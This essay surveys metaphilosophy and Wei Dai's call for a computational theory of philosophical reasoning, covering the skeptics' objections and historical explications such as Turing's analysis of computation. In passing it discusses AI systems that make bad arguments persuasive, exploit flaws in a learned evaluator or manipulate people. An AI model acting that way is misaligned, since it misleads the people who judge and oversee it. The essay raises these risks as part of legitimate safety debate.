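# What would count as progress toward a computational theory of philosophical reasoning

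## What is a computational theory of philosophical reasoning, and who wants one?

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how it works and how people ought to do it. People who work on it ask what methods philosophers use, whether those methods deserve trust, and whether philosophy makes progress the way physics does. Some prefer another name, such as "philosophy of philosophy", and the choice can reflect a philosophical view. Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, rejects the word "metaphilosophy" because he denies that anyone can or should study philosophical method from a philosophically neutral position (quoted in *The Unexamined Philosophy Is Not Worth Doing*).

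A computational theory of philosophical reasoning would describe that reasoning precisely enough for a machine to run it or for a mathematician to prove theorems about it. Nobody has produced one, though Wei Dai has been asking for one since 2010. Forethought, which interviewed him for its podcast, introduces him as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and cryptocurrency and his long-standing contributions to AI safety. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai argued that the designers of a safe and very capable AI would have to solve either most of the open problems in philosophy or metaphilosophy. He thought metaphilosophy was slightly easier, or at least less studied, and wrote of "mechanizing the process of philosophy".

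Such a theory could be descriptive, explaining how people do philosophy, or normative, explaining how they should do it. Similarly, psychologists study how people make decisions, while decision theorists study which decisions are rational. Dai wants a normative theory because, as he wrote in the comments under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), humans do a lot of bad philosophy and often fail to recognize good philosophy. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. One-boxers take only the opaque box and nearly always get $1 million. Two-boxers argue that the money is already in place, so taking both boxes yields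 $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. Dai roughly estimates that philosophers are evenly divided, and he thinks the two-boxers are wrong. If he is right, even a perfect description of how professional philosophers reason would include their error.

He concedes that a descriptive theory would be a very helpful first step. He also hopes that many people would find a normative theory correct and so trust a machine built on it. That would be hard to achieve. About half of philosophers would disagree at first with a theory that endorsed one-boxing, for example, and some of them would count that against the theory.

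### Theory and capability

A machine might do philosophy well without anybody having a theory of how. *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (Dai, 2013) distinguishes two designs. In a "black-box" design, the AI draws on the minds of one or more human philosophers to work through philosophical problems, and its builders never learn what doing philosophy consists of. In a "white-box" design, the builders understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. Dai also allowed for mixtures of the two. A language model trained on the writings of philosophers is close to a black-box design. It may produce a good argument, but nobody can explain why its way of producing arguments should lead to good ones.

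How a program works matters more when its output is hard to check. A commenter under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* imagined two programs whose novels no reviewer could tell from a human's. One fills in a fixed template using statistics about words and sentences. The other invents characters, simulates their emotions and lets them interact. The commenter thought only the second amounts to an understanding of how people write novels. Another commenter objected that AI research exists to get things done, by whatever method. That objection is fair for novels, since readers can judge a novel without knowing how its author worked, and fairer still for chess, where the result of the game shows which player did better. Most philosophical questions have no agreed answers to check a program's output against, so a theory would have to provide some of the confidence that winning provides in chess.

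A proposal in the comments on Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) is meant to provide that confidence without a theory. Researchers would build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and test them against one another and against samples of human reasoning kept out of the training data. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could start to rely on them. Dai answered that all the models may fail on entire classes of philosophical problems, and that nobody would think to test for this because nobody would yet have realized that such problems exist. The proposal could still work, but agreement would be limited evidence that the models are right, because models that learned from the same body of writing can share its blind spots.

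### The target

In the same exchange, Dai said he instead wants to understand what people are really doing, or should be doing, when they do philosophy, as well as we now understand "doing math" and "doing science", and ideally better.

Modern logic defines a mathematical proof exactly, as a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A computer can therefore check a proof line by line without any mathematical intuition. Logic does not determine which axioms to adopt, and it gives little help in finding interesting theorems, so it covers only part of doing mathematics. Still, because of this definition, two mathematicians who disagree about a proof know what would end the disagreement.

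The nearest equivalent for science is Solomonoff induction, a formal rule for predicting the next observation in a sequence. It considers every pattern that a computer could generate and gives simpler patterns more weight. No real computer can carry it out in full. Dai also objected in 2010 that a machine running only on this rule could never notice that the rule itself was wrong. People can at least ask whether it is wrong, and some think they have found faults in it. The rule does not capture whatever they are doing when they ask. This is part of why Dai does not expect a good theory of induction to also serve as a theory of philosophy.

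Dai wrote in the discussion under *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) that for philosophy itself "there's nothing even remotely like them". The post contrasts Dai's view with Williamson's, which is that philosophy is one more science and differs from the others no more than they differ among themselves. Dai asks why, if that is so, we understand how philosophy works so much less well than we understand how the other sciences work. This is a good question, but the lag alone is weak evidence against Williamson. Mathematicians proved theorems for more than two thousand years before logicians said exactly what a proof was, and the nature of mathematics did not change when they did.

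### A three-part model

The closest Dai has come to a sketch of the missing theory is a short passage in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. He divides philosophical reasoning into three activities:

- proposing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, according to some implicit probability distribution;
- evaluating the ideas and arguments already on the table;
- updating a hidden state, in the light of past ideas and arguments, which changes how one proposes and evaluates from then on.

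Dai gives no symbols, but a few make the structure clearer. A thinker in state *s* draws a new argument *a* from a distribution *P*(*a* | *s*), gives it a score *V*(*a*, *s*), and moves to a new state *s*′ = *U*(*s*, *a*). Because *P* and *V* both depend on *s*, an argument heard today changes which arguments will occur to the thinker tomorrow and how good they will seem.

Suppose Anna claims that knowing something means having a true belief and a good reason for it. Ben thinks of a man who reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The man's belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but he doesn't seem to know the time. Anna accepts the example and adds a condition that the reason must not rest on a false assumption, which rules out the man because he assumed the clock was running. Ben then thinks of a driver in an area with dozens of barn fronts with nothing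 behind them, who happens to look at the one real barn and thinks "there's a barn". Her reasoning doesn't seem to rest on a false assumption, but many people hesitate to say that she knows it's a barn.

The definition, the clock, the repair and the barn are all proposals. Anna's acceptance of the clock and the hesitation over the driver are evaluations. The updating is harder to see. After the clock, Ben has learned to look for beliefs that are true by luck, which may be why he thought of the barn quickly. Anna has perhaps grown wary of definitions that gain a clause with every counterexample, and would now rate her own repair lower than she did when she offered it. A transcript of the conversation would include every proposal and most of the evaluations, but would show what changed in Anna and Ben only through its effects.

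Dai sees trouble here for machine learning, in which a program learns a skill from examples. He gives some chance of success to a plan based on evaluation, in which people judge a large number of arguments, a program learns to predict their verdicts, and a standard search procedure looks for the argument the program scores highest. But the plan leaves out proposing and updating, and he sees no way to be confident that this is harmless in the long run without a deeper understanding of metaphilosophy. The search can also turn up arguments that exploit mistakes in the learned evaluator. He thought learning the other two activities would be very hard or impossible, because there is too little training data for proposing, and updating would require learning a state that nobody can observe. He compares human philosophy to a machine that may keep revising its output indefinitely. Someone who copies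 such a machine from its visible behavior cannot tell whether the copy will end up at the same answers.

Dai posted this on February 10, 2019, four days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and part of it is now dated. Language models can now produce as many arguments and objections as one wants on any philosophical topic, so "very hard or impossible" is too strong if proposing means coming up with plausible candidates. Whether these include the rare one that reorients a debate is a separate question. The point about updating has held up better, since more text does not make a hidden state visible. By 2023, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai was unsure how strong the argument was. He also worried that a model might learn to do good philosophy from its reading and then lose the ability in later training, when human raters reward whatever looks convincing to them.

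### The practical motive

Dai's interest is partly curiosity, but the urgency comes from AI. Machine-learning systems tend to go wrong in situations unlike those in their training. He argues in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that humans sometimes notice that a case is new, feel confused, and fall back on philosophical reasoning, which is general but very slow. For example, people haven't settled whether moral concern should extend to insects, or to programs that learn by trial and reward, and they have mostly been able to leave such questions open. An AI system with wide responsibilities would have to make decisions that depend on the answers, and often it couldn't avoid deciding by waiting.

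Dai thinks a powerful AI that acted on wrong philosophical ideas could waste most of the future's potential value, even if it did just what its makers intended. People can't count on catching the error by asking the AI to justify itself, because a capable enough system could make a bad argument persuasive. Among other things, he hopes metaphilosophy will lead to an AI that can "distinguish between good arguments and merely persuasive arguments".

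*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai 2019) considers five approaches, and a theory is only one of them. People could solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program in the solutions. They could solve metaphilosophy, so that the AI can work out the solutions itself. Or they could have the AI learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or consult simulated humans. The last two approaches, which other people had proposed, would allow more time to find answers. Humanity might halt technological progress after AI but before it settles space, and think for thousands or millions of years, a period that some writers call the long reflection. Or AI systems might remain "corrigible", meaning open to correction by their users, and protect those users who care about philosophy until the answers arrive. Dai argues that every one of these could easily go wrong, given commercial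 and political competition and human weaknesses, so a good outcome is harder to reach than it looks.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that he was most optimistic about corrigible AI, and that if such systems came first, they could then help with metaphilosophy. Dai answered that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI built before much progress on it probably won't help much. Shah did not see why this followed and called the point a crux for him. It is probably the crux of the debate, because people have little reason to want a theory now if they expect AI systems to become good philosophers in the ordinary course of development, and much more reason if they doubt that, or doubt that anyone could tell.

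Few people have taken up this work. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Thane Ruthenis (2024) writes of an "algorithm of philosophical reasoning" that he thinks is also used outside philosophy, in research that has no established framework yet. The *Meta Philosophy* page of the forum LessWrong lists a 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, with $25,000 in prizes. One commenter on Dai's 2023 post would rather start with a general theory of agents and then use it to model an agent that reasons about philosophical questions.

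In that post Dai described four acquaintances who had thought about the problem. One expected to hand philosophical questions over to uploaded human minds. Another had an idea they were sure would work, but was too busy to write it up. A third kept the subject at the back of their mind, and the fourth thought it important but was better suited to other work. Dai wrote that he was not making much progress on his own, and some who replied doubted that "metaphilosophy" names a definite problem.

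## What exactly do the skeptics object to?

Most of the objections come from the long 2023 discussion under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. Several of the people who raised them are sympathetic. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner who was then building a company, wrote that he had a very deep interest in the topic and was glad that people like Dai exist, but he also gave the longest list of reasons for not working on it. The complaints are separate and don't all amount to calling metaphilosophy too vague, so a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

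### Too broad

Leahy first objected that, by definition, anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem reaches metaphilosophy. He wrote that someone who uses a category containing everything is usually confused, though he did not say this of Dai. Dai had reported almost the same thing himself. He became interested in science at ten and kept asking where each subject came from, which led him through the philosophy of science, probability and decision theory to metaphilosophy at about 35. It seemed to him that "all roads lead to metaphilosophy", and he wondered why hardly anyone else had reached it.

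Both can be right about where the roads lead. People who keep asking why a bridge stands up end with the physics of atoms, yet physics is still a coherent category because physicists can say what their theories rule out. Another commenter said that some people define the hypothesis that the universe is a simulation so generally that no observation could count against it, then draw conclusions that follow only from a narrower version. A defender of metaphilosophy could make the same mistake.

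So a usable definition has to leave something out, as Dai's starting point in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* does. It defines philosophy as what people do when they try to answer confusing questions, or questions for which they have no other established method. Whether a drug lowers blood pressure is not a philosophical question, because researchers know how to run a trial. But nobody knows what the equivalent of a trial would be for deciding whether it is worse to let a thousand people each have a headache than to let one person go blind, which makes that question philosophical.

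This definition mentions only what philosophers lack, not what they do instead, which a programmer would need to know. Under it, the same question can also count as philosophy in one century and not in another, since people once had no established method for asking what matter is made of. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy and Wisdom*, Ruthenis also considers defining philosophy as the study of confusing questions, but he is more exact about wisdom. In his account, a wise person takes a rule of thumb for planning or inference and predicts what would happen in the world if an agent used it. A programmer could at least try to build a system that does this. To meet Leahy's complaint, someone would have to define philosophy just as exactly, so that two people using the definition would sort the same samples of reasoning in the same way.

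### A leftover category

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, doubts that such a definition would pick out anything interesting. She thinks philosophy consists of all the domains where people have not agreed on clear criteria of success, and that once they agree, they stop calling the domain philosophy. A domain may lack criteria today partly by coincidence, so these domains need not have anything else in common. She would therefore start from a theory of agents. Another commenter, also wary of the label, preferred to collect interesting questions first and see later whether they form a natural group.

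"Weed" is a category of this type. Gardeners call a plant a weed when it grows where they don't want it, so botanists have no reason to expect a separate biology of weeds. Still, weeds tend to share some traits, such as fast growth and plentiful seeds, because those traits help a plant spread to places where it isn't wanted. Questions that go without agreed standards for centuries may likewise share something that prevents agreement.

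Whether they do is partly an empirical matter. It would count against Kosoy if people who reason well about free will also reasoned better about infinite populations than their general intelligence would predict, or if one argumentative move, such as splitting a question into two, kept helping in areas with no subject matter in common. If researchers found nothing like this, they would need several theories instead of one, which would be a smaller loss than it sounds. Dai told a commenter that he would welcome a simple framework with firm foundations, but would settle for less.

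### No right way to do it

Leahy also thinks it plausible that there is no "correct" metaphilosophy. People may just make things up from their prior assumptions and surroundings, and there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. He didn't rule out a correct one, since people did find something universal in computation. Dai answered that this was "definitely a possibility", that he had considered it himself, and that he wished more people would study it.

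Leahy does not conclude that all philosophy is equally good. When a commenter objected that his view would make the words "good philosophy" meaningless, he replied with a comparison to optimizers, the procedures that adjust a neural network during training. He assumes that no single optimizer solves every problem, but some are better than others at the problems people care about. This comparison helps Dai, perhaps more than Leahy intended, because mathematicians have exact theories about optimizers and can prove how fast a procedure approaches the solution for a given class of problems. A theory of philosophical reasoning could have the same form, specifying a purpose while leaving open which purposes are right.

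Some disagreements may also be shallower than they look. One commenter suggested that the two sides in Newcomb's problem are answering different questions. Two-boxers say which decision is most useful in the situation, while one-boxers say which decision the most useful general decision procedure would produce. The commenter offered this only as an example of what a solution might look like. It doesn't settle the problem, because the player still has to take one box or two and so has to decide which question to act on.

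Another participant argued that if Leahy is right and philosophy has no right answers about method, nobody can expect a very capable AI to discover them. People would have to work out which ways of handling such questions they themselves endorse before handing decisions to agents smarter than they are. Leahy called this "not an unreasonable position", but thought the best route was to improve how people coordinate and form beliefs, which he doesn't expect them to have time to do.

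### Human-like philosophy

Joe Carlsmith (2026) developed a similar thought at length in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, but he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. People easily apply a concept such as knowledge to ordinary cases, and philosophers try to work out how it extends to unusual ones like the stopped clock. Carlsmith argues that AI systems will have to extend human concepts too, because they will keep meeting situations unlike those in their training.

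There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the question of whether medical experiments on pigs are morally acceptable. People can still care a great deal that it is done their way, even if they could not describe that way and it depends on accidents of human psychology. So Carlsmith asks for "human-like" philosophy, meaning the sort that humans would endorse on reflection, and leaves open whether it is also correct. Teaching it to an AI might be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics.

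Carlsmith separates the capability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. He thinks sufficiently advanced AIs will probably get the capability by default, so he worries more about whether they will use it. His main example is manipulation. An advanced AI could predict in detail how people will respond to whatever it tells them, so it would constantly have to decide which ways of influencing them are acceptable. Often it could not settle this by asking them, because if it knew that one wording would get a yes and another a no, it would already have to decide which influence was acceptable in order to choose the wording.

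An AI's reasoning need not match human reasoning perfectly. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest in every case that matters, and so could an AI whose idea differs a little from both. Carlsmith also denies that anyone needs to "meta-solve" philosophy now, in the sense of knowing what procedure will eventually settle all its questions. People have never known this, but they do need to take the next few steps well.

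If Carlsmith is right, a theory would still have something definite to describe, just as a grammar of Finnish can be accurate or inaccurate even though no language is the correct one. But the comparison makes philosophy look more settled than it is, because Finnish speakers agree about nearly all ordinary sentences, while philosophers often disagree about the basic cases. Carlsmith grants that different humans might endorse different ways of reasoning even after reflection, and treats "whose version of philosophy?" as parallel to the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned to.

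Dai argues in a reply in the comments that people disagree so much that much of human philosophy has to be wrong, even within one tradition. The builders of an AI would seemingly have to impose their own tradition on everyone else, or have the AI reproduce either the whole range of human philosophies or some compromise among them, and he finds none of these options acceptable. He also thinks human evaluations stop being safe once a superhuman system optimizes for them, and he worries that AIs could overtake humans in most areas but still lag in philosophy when it is too late to pause. He later saw one narrow way out, in which the AIs themselves realize that they are bad at philosophy and what follows from that.

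Disagreement doesn't always mean that someone is wrong. Two people who contradict each other can't both be right if their question has an answer, but where part of the philosophical method is contingent, as Carlsmith suspects, they may differ without either being mistaken. We can find out by seeing whether people with different starting points, given time and good arguments, move toward the same ways of reasoning. If they do, it matters less whose philosophy the AI learns, but otherwise a theory would have to come in several versions.

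### Going in a circle

Knowing what humans would endorse on reflection requires knowing what counts as good reflection, which is itself a philosophical question. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay warned him against building reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy. Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches after adjusting particular judgments and general principles until they fit each other. Many philosophers aim for it, but some reject it as a method, so a definition that included it would take a side.

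Kosoy had made the general point in the 2023 discussion. People have to use some metaphilosophy to solve any philosophical problem, including the problem of metaphilosophy itself. She thought progress was still possible, and concluded that an informal standard will do. By this standard, an answer is good when it seems intuitive, logically consistent and simple after enough reflection, which includes looking at special cases and connecting the answer to empirical data. Somebody replied that intuitions vary, and that this is one reason philosophers tend not to converge. So even if the informal standard is good enough for a careful person to work with, it may lead different people to different results.

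Jessica Taylor, another researcher in the discussion, responded to the circularity itself. People may need a theory of norms to do metaphilosophy, metaphilosophy to do better philosophy, and philosophy to get a theory of norms, but they can use early versions of each theory to build later ones. Programmers do the same with compilers, which are programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run. They often write a language's compiler in that same language. They can do this because somebody first made a crude compiler by other means, used it to translate a better one, and so on.

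Taylor also thinks much of the material comes from outside the circle. Most of what people do isn't philosophy, so they can learn good practice mainly from other activities and apply it to philosophy. For instance, if lying is wrong in general, it is also wrong to lie about philosophy.

The compiler comparison leaves out how programmers know that the new version is better. They run the translated programs and check the results, though even this can miss a fault. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that a compiler could copy a flaw into every later compiler built with it, while their source code showed no sign of it. An early philosophical mistake could survive revision in the same way if people used it to judge each revision.

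Taylor speculated that some circular-looking reasoning can be made valid and some can't. Her model was a group of people who rate one another's helpfulness and support those who help helpful people, and she admitted to finding the idea confusing herself. A small example of such a group shows how it might work. Carla finds Dev and Emil equally helpful, and each of them finds only Carla helpful. Everyone divides their own score among the people they find helpful, and a person's score is whatever they receive. Writing *c*, *d* and *e* for the three scores gives

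*c* = *d* + *e*, *d* = *c*/2, *e* = *c*/2.

If the scores add up to 1, the only solution is *c* = 1/2 and *d* = *e* = 1/4, so the definition fixes every score even though it is circular. But if all three scores start at 1/3, recalculating them gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, then 1/3 each again, and so on forever. If each score moves only halfway toward its new value, they reach the solution in one step. So the existence of a consistent answer doesn't guarantee that repeated revision will find it. An adequate reply to the charge of circularity would include a proof that some particular way of revising settles on an answer, and a reason to think that the answer is good.

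### Reasoning without contact with reality

Leahy believes that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly check their reasoning against reality. If each step in an argument has a 95% chance of being sound, and the errors are independent, a twenty-step argument has only about a 36% chance of being sound throughout. Leahy expected that building a company would clear up more of his confusion about philosophy than thinking hard in isolation would.

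Dai found this hard to make sense of. He asked which philosophical questions Leahy expected to clarify this way, and who had ever succeeded in doing so. Leahy answered that the more natural question is what anyone can make progress on *without* constant feedback. Physicists build particle accelerators and space telescopes to get evidence about fundamental questions, and he thought philosophers would need to do something equivalent, such as create institutions, build new technology and persuade people. He added that raising money and debating people live had made him far less confused, even about his own values. He thought someone who really solved metaphilosophy could do astonishing things, such as persuade billionaires or found organizations that last for generations.

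Leahy named nobody who had settled a philosophical question by these means, so Dai's second request went unanswered. His remedy also seems less convincing than his diagnosis. Someone who is good at making bad arguments can persuade billionaires too, and a company's profits do not show whether insects deserve moral concern. Mathematicians build very long chains of abstract reasoning without any accelerators, because they can check each step of a proof. Leahy has shown that philosophers need some kind of check, but it doesn't have to be a company.

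Carlsmith agrees that philosophy, especially ethics, lacks the kind of feedback forecasters get. Forecasters can't yet grade a prediction about the next decade, but they can grade short-range and old predictions and learn from them. In philosophy, people can observe how opinion changes and where it settles, but they still wouldn't know whether the consensus is right.

One participant in the 2023 discussion suggested that philosophers use rules of thumb that people learn where feedback exists, and try them on more abstract questions. One example was the Dutch book, an idea from betting. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They then spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers use this guaranteed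 loss to argue that rational beliefs must follow the laws of probability. The other example was Socrates, who argued that virtue might be the same in men and women because strength and health are. If philosophy works this way, the risk of error grows as philosophers apply their rules further from where they learned them.

Dai replied that the borrowing account didn't fit his own experience. He had worked on decision theory and on how to reason about one's own place in the world, and couldn't identify the rules he had supposedly imported. Perhaps he had used something like "computer science is cool", but a rule that coarse doesn't explain detailed philosophical reasoning. His difficulty is only weak evidence against the account, since people often can't report the rules they use. Someone could test the account more directly by taking questions that once looked philosophical and now have accepted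 answers, and checking whether a method that wasn't given those answers would have favored them.

### Years without results

Another commenter asked whether more people would have followed Dai if he had made more concrete progress he could show them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had built a community around rationality by writing a great deal, including fan fiction, though the commenter saw few actual results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a theoretical AI safety organization, had started a line of research in which people still make slow but legible progress, mostly outside peer-reviewed journals. Researchers at the large AI companies had salaries, conferences, and products that used their work. The commenter saw no similar effort to build a community around metaphilosophy, and no published results that would draw others' attention to a research agenda they could join.

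The record partly supports this. Most of Dai's posts on the subject consist of distinctions and warnings, which readers can accept but which give them nothing to do next. LessWrong may have encouraged this. *Wei Dai's Shortform* describes it as a community whose members gain status by pointing out where others haven't been careful or skeptical enough. Rewarding such criticism is a good way to expose weak arguments, but it gives people less reason to build something that others can extend.

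Still, a few people working part-time for a decade is a weak test. One commenter pointed out that most ideas promoted by one person without institutional backing get little uptake, so the lack of response is unsurprising. A harsher critic called the approach a dead end, saying that people smarter than either Dai or the critic had long pursued it without getting far. But most of those people were trying to answer philosophical questions, and few tried to describe the method precisely enough for a machine.

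Academic philosophers may also have had the wrong incentives. A participant who had gone to graduate school in philosophy guessed that each year a few hundred people follow their questions down to foundations, as Dai did, then enroll in a philosophy program and settle for good publications in some subfield. One professor had a cynical theory that authors should leave out any interesting flaw they find in their own argument, because reviewers would spot it, see a chance to publish a reply, and recommend the paper. If this happens at all often, the published record is a poor guide to how much progress was possible. A single result that a stranger picked up and extended would weaken the objection.

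### How narrow should the question be?

In a 2026 exchange between two LessWrong commenters, one of them raised a more practical version of the breadth complaint. This critic accepted that some people should work on metaphilosophy but wanted its scope to be far narrower than "solve all the problems" or finding a perfect ground truth for everything. The critic feared that Dai and others had constructed a problem with no solution, and that people might then use that to justify policies with very large downsides, such as a pause in AI development. The critic suggested that philosophy combined with politics, including deals between people with different values, might secure perhaps 80–90% of the future's value much more easily than all of it.

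The other commenter replied that narrowing the problem too early leads people back to the strategies they hoped to find an alternative to. People take an interest in metaphilosophy because their ways of judging the current plan may be badly wrong. If they use those same ways of judging to choose a manageable piece of the problem, they may choose one that can't reveal the mistake. This commenter asked only that metaphilosophy be part of a varied portfolio of work, and wondered whether the critic thought even one full-time researcher was too many.

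They also disagreed about whether Forethought already does metaphilosophy. The critic said it more or less does, in its work on large strategic questions about AI, and the defender said it doesn't do what Dai means by the word. The defender dislikes the word and proposed replacing it with a term such as "rigorous epistemology". Both want some of this work done but can't agree on whether a particular organization is doing it, so the work needs a clearer definition before anyone decides how much to spend on it.

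A researcher can start with a narrow problem without making broad assumptions about philosophy. For example, they could study how far a counterexample should lower someone's confidence in a definition without supposing that all of philosophy consists of definitions and counterexamples. The defender's warning applies when the researcher starts to suppose that it does.

### Definition, feedback and priority

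Leahy also declined to join Dai because metaphilosophy seemed to him important but less urgent. In 2023 he thought humanity might be only years from extinction unless it made very rapid progress on regulation and AI safety. He favored legal limits on the computing power that companies may use to train a model, which would also give philosophers more time. Dai worried that governments might lift the limits as soon as someone solved the problem of making AIs do what their users intend, so that quick success there would leave less time for philosophy. Dai also thought he was less likely to do harm by studying metaphilosophy than any other AI-related topic.

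This dispute is about priority. So is most of the argument over missing results, which concerns whether more people should join. The complaints about breadth and leftover categories are about definition, as is the possibility that there is no right way to philosophize, because it bears on what a theory would be about. Leahy's demand for contact with reality is about feedback. So is the circularity problem, since people who judge a new method by their old one have no independent check. The 2026 dispute is partly about definition and partly about priority.

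Only the objections about definition and feedback affect whether anyone could recognize progress. If Leahy is right about urgency, a good theory of philosophical reasoning might arrive too late or take too many resources, but people could still tell it was good. They would need a definition to say what it was a theory of, and feedback to tell it from a bad one.

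## How did other vague ideas become exact?

In the early 1930s thousands of people calculated for a living, but nobody could say exactly what made something calculable. By the end of 1936 mathematicians had a definition and had used it to settle one of the best-known open questions in logic. So people can research a subject before they can define it. In this case the definition came out of the research. Other vague ideas have been harder to make exact. Scientific induction, for example, became exact only in part, and an earlier attempt to turn it into a branch of logic failed in its main aim.

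### Explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of work explication, which means replacing a vague concept with an exact one that serves the same purpose better. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, he wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. In 2006 astronomers defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is heavy enough to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighborhood around its orbit. Of the nine familiar planets, only Pluto lost its status, so the new concept is similar to the old one but not identical. It is also more exact, and its three conditions are simple enough. Carnap measured a concept's fruitfulness by how many general laws or theorems people can state with it, and he thought fruitfulness could justify larger changes. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish because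 a concept of fish that excluded whales was more useful to them.

Carnap wanted people to clarify a vague notion with examples before replacing it with an exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* mentions the logician Alfred Tarski, whose definition of truth covers "true" as in "true sentence" but not as in "true friend". Tarski could explain this before he had the definition. So Leahy's complaint that metaphilosophy is too broad is a good reason to start with examples, but not a reason to wait.

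The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that giving rules for a new scientific concept does not solve a philosophical problem about the everyday one. He thought it was merely "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many of these problems come from the imprecision of everyday language, and disappear when people restate them in more precise language. A theory of philosophical reasoning would meet the same objection. If it classified the best argument of a two-boxer on Newcomb's problem as bad philosophy, the two-boxer could answer that the theory was about something else. The objection is weaker when the new concept gives the right answer in every case people were already sure about, as the exact concept of calculation did.

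### Turing's clerk

One such vague idea was the "effective method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives the usual conditions: the method has finitely many exact instructions, it produces its result in finitely many steps, a person could in principle carry it out with only pencil and paper, and it requires no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. These conditions are still inexact, because they rely on the word "insight", which is no more exact than "effective".

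Mathematicians didn't need an exact definition of "effective method" until they wanted to prove that some problem has no such method. In 1928 David Hilbert posed the problem of finding an effective method for determining whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. (First-order logic is the basic formal language of "all", "some", "and" and "not".) If someone had found one, other mathematicians would have recognized it without a definition. But proving that none exists required a claim about all possible methods, including those nobody had thought of.

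Alan Turing began with the person doing the work. Epstein and Carnielli (1989) reprint the central passage of his 1936 paper in *Turing and Post on Computability*. The word "computer" there means a human clerk, and Turing argues for one limit after another on what the clerk can do:

- The clerk can work on a single strip of paper divided into squares. A page's second dimension is convenient, but calculation never depends on it.
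- The clerk uses finitely many symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would differ too little to tell apart. This costs the clerk little, because strings of symbols, such as 17, can do the work of new ones.
- The clerk can take in only so many squares at once. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
- Only finitely many "states of mind" matter, since with infinitely many the clerk would confuse some of them. A clerk who needs more can write more on the paper.
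- In one step the clerk changes at most one symbol, or looks at squares within a fixed distance of the last ones.

The clerk's state of mind and the symbols in view then determine both the next action and the next state of mind.

Turing considered the objection to the last limit on the list that readers of a mathematical paper seem to jump straight to "Theorem 12", however far away it is. He answered that this works only while the numbers are short. To find Theorem 157767733443477, the reader has to compare digits one by one, perhaps ticking them off in pencil, so the apparent jump is a series of small steps.

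After this the machine is easy to design. It has one internal configuration for each of the clerk's states of mind, it scans as many squares as the clerk can see, and a finite table gives its next move. For example, a machine that adds one to a binary number starts at the right-hand end. If it reads a 1, it writes 0, moves one square left and reads again. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

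Turing also gave a version that replaces states of mind with written notes, for readers who distrust talk of such states. The clerk does one step, writes a note explaining how to go on, and leaves. Whoever resumes the work needs only the note and the strip of paper.

### Agreement among definitions

Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, had published *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* a few months earlier (Church, 1936). He proposed to replace a "somewhat vague intuitive notion" of calculability with either of two exact ones. One, lambda-definability, rests on repeatedly substituting formulas into other formulas. The other, recursiveness, came from work by Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand. A function is recursive if you can derive each of its values from a finite list of equations. Two equations are enough for addition: *x* + 1 is the number after *x*, and *x* plus the number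 after *y* is the number after *x* + *y*.

Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that these two definitions cover exactly the same functions. Church wrote that the match between two such different definitions strengthened his reasons for accepting them. Turing then proved that his machines cover the same functions too. Emil Post, who did not know of Turing's paper, described a worker who walks along a row of boxes marking and erasing strokes, and his definition also turned out to be equivalent. If the definitions had been somewhat arbitrary, they would probably have covered different functions.

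When Church suggested lambda-definability to Gödel as a definition of computability, Gödel called the idea "thoroughly unsatisfactory". He seems to have been convinced only by Turing's analysis. His caution was reasonable, since definitions by people in the same circle could agree and still all leave out the same thing. Turing gave a reason to think that nothing was missing, and anyone who had done sums on paper could check his premises. Gödel later called the result "both correct and unique".

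Post thought Church was wrong to present the idea as a definition. He regarded it as a hypothesis about what human beings can do, one that needed "continual verification". Church was confident that it would survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* describes Church's letter to the logician Pepis, who believed that some calculable functions are not recursive. Church answered that finding one would mean discovering an "utterly new principle of logic", because no known system of logic could prove all the function's values.

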